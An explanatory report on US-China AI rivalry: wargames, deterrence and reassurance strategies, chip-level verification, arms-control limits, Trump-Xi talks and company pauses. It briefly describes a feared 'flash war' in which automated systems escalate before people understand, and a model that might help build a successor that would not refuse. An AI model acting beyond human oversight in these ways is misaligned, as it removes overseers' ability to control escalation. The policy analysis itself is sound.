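Predd and colleagues reported on the first scenario, Two Moonshots, in October 2025. China announces it will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within twelve months. At the same time, an American company says it has already built AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. Participants must judge whether the company's claim is true while they decide how to respond to China.

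RAND ran the scenario six times. Girven, describing the results for RAND, writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with so much technical and political uncertainty. Across the runs, participants needed a reliable way to check technical claims, faster threat analysis and better arrangements for working with AI companies.

Participants needed outside verification to judge a claim by a company in their own country, even though their government could question and inspect that company. Anyone relying on MAIM would find a Chinese laboratory much harder to assess, and the laboratory would have reasons to hide or exaggerate its progress.

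Six runs of one scenario can reveal problems that officials haven't thought about, but not how often a real government would choose to attack. The scenario also puts participants on the American side, so they can only guess how Chinese leaders would react to sabotage.

Another game, Intelligence Rising, typically has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers report that a race usually emerges. Companies stress safety to governments, but often give it low priority in private. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers have become more worried about this over time.

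The developers also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. MAIM's critics fear this combination, in which an attack gains some time but gives the victim a reason to hit back. The developers drew these lessons from watching many games, not from a controlled experiment, and "sometimes" could mean anything from a few games to nearly half. Players also know that the game will end in a few hours. A team that is losing near the end has little to lose by gambling on an attack, whereas a real government would have to live with the consequences.

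## What could reduce the pressure to race or strike

A government will attack a rival's AI programme only if it believes that the attack would probably work, that it could bear the consequences and that waiting would be worse. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups ways of preventing such attacks by which of these beliefs they change. Denial makes an attack look likely to fail, punishment makes the consequences look too severe, and reassurance makes an attack look unnecessary.

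Suppose a government values stopping its rival's project at 100. It expects an attack to succeed half the time and to bring losses of 30, mostly through retaliation, so attacking is worth 20 on average. The rival could reduce this to −10 with defences that cut the chance of success to 20%, threats that raise the expected losses to 60, or assurances that make stopping the project worth only 40.

### Making an attack fail

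A country can defend its AI industry by shooting down missiles, hiding facilities, strengthening buildings and networks, and keeping spare capacity in several places. These measures work even if the rival believes none of the country's threats or promises. But the country has to pay for them in advance, and tight security and duplicate sites slow its own AI research. An attacker can also choose the weakest point, so air defences around every data centre achieve little if a bribed engineer can damage the model. The worst weaknesses may not be obvious, so Mueller recommends "red teams" that play the attacker.

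Denial works poorly against cheap attacks. If a cyberattack costs only 1 in the example above, it is worth trying whenever its chance of success exceeds 1%. Good defences would still limit the damage, but they wouldn't stop the attempts. Denial, as Mueller describes it, also includes striking the attacker's weapons before it can use them. Mueller warns that such strikes between the United States and China could lead to a major war.

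In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a national strategy largely on denial. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or slow it. The strategy is inspired by what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, such as second-strike capability.

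Rideout doesn't require trust in China or a correct forecast of when AGI will arrive, but it does require the United States to develop countermeasures quickly enough. If a rival can build a new weapon in three months and the countermeasure takes a year, the United States is exposed for nine months. Some countermeasures could also alarm China, as American missile defence already does. The strategy suits a rich country with many data centres much better than a middle power with one or two.

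Spending on resilience can also pay for itself. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could grow into a decisive competitive edge. For example, if two economies of equal size each gain 3% a year from AI, but accidents cost one 1% a year and the other 2%, the first will be about 22% larger after 20 years.

### Making an attack costly

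The United States and China already have armed forces that can retaliate, so threatening retaliation may cost them less than building new defences. The risk of nuclear war probably deters large attacks on either country's AI industry. But neither would plausibly use nuclear weapons over a corrupted training run, so deterring that kind of sabotage requires a smaller threat that is believable and still painful enough to matter.

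Retaliating in kind may not be enough to deter an attack on the leader's AI projects. A state that is losing the race might sacrifice its own projects to destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook to take a queen. The leader would then have to threaten something the attacker values more, such as its trade or armed forces. Carrying out that threat would escalate the conflict, so the attacker might doubt that the leader would do it.

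An attacker that expects to stay anonymous has even less reason to fear retaliation. If retaliation would do it 60 units of harm but it expects only a 20% chance of being identified, the expected harm is 12. Raising that chance to 80% increases the expected harm to 48 without any new weapons. Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks clearly desirable because it strengthens deterrence without threatening states that haven't attacked. He also notes that an attack small enough to hide may do less damage.

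### Making an attack unnecessary

Threats work badly against a government that thinks peace will ruin it. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 despite poor prospects because its leaders thought not attacking would be worse. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders reasoning the same way if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

Reassurance could include joint AI projects, exchanges of technology, or more openness about what each side is building. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals trust actions more than words. He thinks rewards work best when they last only as long as the other side behaves well. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military power. The US government has limited control over such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investors by making dramatic predictions.

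Reassuring a rival can conflict with limiting its ability to attack. A country can't both protect its data centres and leave them exposed to calm its rival. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's fear but improve its ability to attack.

Mazarr tries to combine the two approaches in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", which he offers as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI abroad, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-related emergencies.

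Mazarr puts most weight on preparation because he expects a series of separate dangers rather than one sudden shift in power. Someone might use AI to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, or a model might cause unintended harm. Secure networks and tested recovery plans would help with many of these dangers, while bombing Chinese data centres would do little about any of them.

He accepts that promises alone can't overcome the distrust between the two countries. His plan would leave much of the race in place, because the two governments can't both be satisfied if each feels safe only when slightly ahead. Hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which he recommends for resilience, would also make it harder for a rival to see that nothing alarming was happening.

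### Showing that a lead is harmless

Patell and Guest study the harder problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. Both a peaceful government and an aggressive one would want to appear peaceful until they had the advantage.

Suppose avoiding a Chinese attack is worth 10 to an American government, whether it is peaceful or aggressive, and an aggressive one also expects to gain 100 by dominating China later. If the United States gives up something worth 5 to show good faith, the peaceful government still gains 5 overall and the aggressive one 105. Both would make the sacrifice, so China couldn't use it to tell them apart. A sacrifice that the United States has to make later regardless of its behaviour would fail for the same reason.

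A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise is more informative, but in this example it would have to be at least 100. A public promise might not carry such a penalty. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country gains from it, and foreign governments may be too weak by then to punish the United States.

Patell and Guest suggest several modest steps the United States could take soon. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand more information about secret AI weapons and require consultation before a first strike. None of these steps would suffice alone, but together they might reassure a government unsure whether it was in danger. They could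 also backfire, since new rules for secret AI weapons might lead other governments to think such weapons were close.

The more speculative proposals would make a broken promise expensive or physically difficult:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This would give a middle power unusual leverage over a superpower, but an American government with overwhelming force might take the chips back.
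- **Active shields.** Engineers could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or only within a certain area. A location limit is simpler, because the weapon needs to know only where it is. Rivals would still have to check that the United States had no unrestricted weapons in reserve.
- **Automatic degradation.** Sensors that detected an American first strike could cut power to important military data centres. An enemy might fake the signal. There is a loose precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

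Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. They also consider building AI that would refuse to help dominate another country. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that refused might still help build a successor that wouldn't refuse. Even a model that never worked on weapons could make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons. A rival would also need to know that no secret model existed.

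### What a chip could prove

Promises about AI would be easier to believe if rivals could check how a country used its compute. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to do this with a "guarantee processor" attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor would let outsiders verify claims about the chip's past and future behaviour, for example that it had been used only for declared training runs, without revealing the model, or that it would block work that broke an agreed rule.

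Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests using such tools to account for most of a country's compute. Inspectors would not have to account for every chip to make secret training slow. Suppose a country has a million chips and can show what 950,000 of them did. If a dangerous training run would take a million chips 30 days, the unexplained 50,000 would need 600 days, even if they worked together perfectly.

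Several problems remain unsolved:

- **Trust in the design.** China would have reason to fear hidden flaws in an American processor, and the United States in a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side supply a processor and that the device lock itself if their outputs disagree. Both sides would still have to trust the case around them, and physical protection is harder to check than software.
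- **Trust in the factory.** Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. One may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.
- **Other chips.** A country could stockpile older chips that lack the processor or make new ones secretly. An international body would need to register factories, chips and data centres, and intelligence agencies would have to look for the rest.

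The technology might take several years to develop, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. It would help little if AGI arrived before then. It also can't reveal what a government intends. A chip can show that a laboratory trained an approved model for scientific research, but not whether an army will use the results.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps and Brundage agree that uncertainty and haste can both cause trouble but disagree about which is worse. Kreps compares the period before AGI to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's limits and had repeated crises. A shorter period would give governments fewer chances to misjudge each other. She also expects AGI to help prevent crises, for instance by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade.

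Her case for speed depends on governments and leading companies being able to follow each other's progress through test results, compute and energy use. She admits that a country could lose by being open while its rival stays secret. A slower race with the same openness might bring much of the same benefit.

Brundage thinks speed makes openness and care less likely. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. Companies used to sometimes hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. In military use, Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and escalate before people understand what is happening.

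Kreps and Brundage also expect different timetables. In 2025, Kreps put AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long wait that could be shortened. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then fits his timetable better than hers. If he is right, the wait is already too short to reduce by much, and there is little time to prepare.

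The choice between a fast and a slow transition depends on how much speed raises the annual risk of war. If that risk is 1%, a ten-year transition carries a total risk of about 10%. If racing cuts the transition to three years but raises the annual risk to 2%, the total falls to about 6%. If it raises the annual risk to 4%, the total rises to about 12%. Nobody can measure these risks, but Kreps's argument fails if racing makes each year much more dangerous.

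Brundage instead proposes that governments agree on standards for perhaps the five to ten most capable AI projects. These would cover human oversight, protection against theft, and limits on help with weapons of mass destruction. Countries that complied could get better access to chips, and those that cheated could face trade penalties or, in extreme cases, military action.

### Why ordinary arms control fits AI badly

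Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubt that inspectors could enforce limits on AI itself. They argue that arms control depends on whether outsiders can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and on how widely the technology has spread through the economy and armed forces.

Outsiders can usually tell a warship from a cargo ship without going aboard. Uranium enrichment is harder to judge from outside, because the same process can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear work takes place in a few specialised facilities, and an inspector who visits a power station learns little about the country's armed forces.

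Military AI can be hard to tell apart from civilian AI, and inspecting it could expose military secrets. The same software might plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and both may run on similar chips. To find out which it does, inspectors might need its code, its data and details of how the army uses it, all of which would help an enemy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections good enough to catch cheating expose too many secrets. Hardware guarantees could shrink the dead zone by proving a few facts without revealing everything else, but only if both sides trusted the hardware.

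Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI distinguishable from civilian AI rather than limiting military AI. They point out that American and Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets were deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s the military had put missiles in hardened underground silos so they could survive an attack, while space agencies kept their rockets above ground. These choices made the two easier to tell apart, although nobody made them for arms control. Armed forces could similarly run AI weapons on distinct hardware and separate networks, or give them a digital watermark that civilian systems lack.

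An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, exclude other suppliers from valuable markets, and help with the cost of compliance. A small group would also agree more easily than nearly 200 countries would.

A state could cheat by showing inspectors marked weapons and secretly using unmarked ones. AI makes this easier, because an army could turn a civilian drone fleet into a weapon with new software. The standards would also do little about a laboratory close to AGI, whose model could alarm rivals before anyone put it in a weapon.

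A cartel might also preserve the leaders' advantage over everyone else. Rules separating civilian and military AI could make the United States and China safer from each other, but they would hinder weaker states that adapt commercial technology for war, as Ukraine does.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By 24 September the two governments had held their first AI dialogue, even though Trump was publicly rejecting such safeguards (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi visited Washington that week and, according to China's account, told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

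That summit produced more than the one in May. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. They also scheduled further AI talks for November.

An incident channel could matter if, for example, an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an American power network without Beijing's knowledge. Beijing could quickly deny responsibility and share technical details, and Washington might delay retaliation while it checked them. The channel would help only if officials answered it promptly and the other side believed them, and it would not limit what either country builds.

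At the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Their agreement to involve people in military decisions came in the same week as new American restrictions on AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the restrictions also covered the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent compute. Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that competition would not affect the agreement, but that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

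Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the chip restrictions could strain the improved relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. In Mueller's terms, the talks offer some reassurance, while the restrictions give China a reason to doubt it. A government can want both a lead in AI and a way to prevent accidents, but its rival has to judge which aim that government cares about more.

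### Pauses and limits proposed by AI companies

Companies can slow down without a treaty. Anthropic delayed work on its next model in November 2026, but forecasters expected only a small effect. A company that pauses alone gains time for safety work, but its competitors can carry on.

Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that rival companies or countries could take small steps together, such as giving advance notice of major model releases, visiting each other's research facilities and working jointly on AI safety. These steps would not stop anyone from building more capable models, but they could make surprises less likely.

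An agreement among developers to limit how capable AI may become, as OpenAI has proposed, could have a larger effect. The main reason not to pause alone is that a developer could lose its position to the others. If every leading developer took part, none would lose its position by waiting.

Such an agreement needs a measure of capability that everyone accepts, but developers already disagree about how to measure it. A single test score would be easy to compare but could miss much of what a model can do.

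If the limit were a score on a test of general knowledge, a developer could train its model to become much better at hacking, and so more dangerous, without raising that score.

Companies could add tests of hacking, biology and AI research, but each new test would give them something else to dispute. An agreement between American companies would also leave out Chinese developers, and the US government would probably press the American companies to end a pause that threatened their lead.
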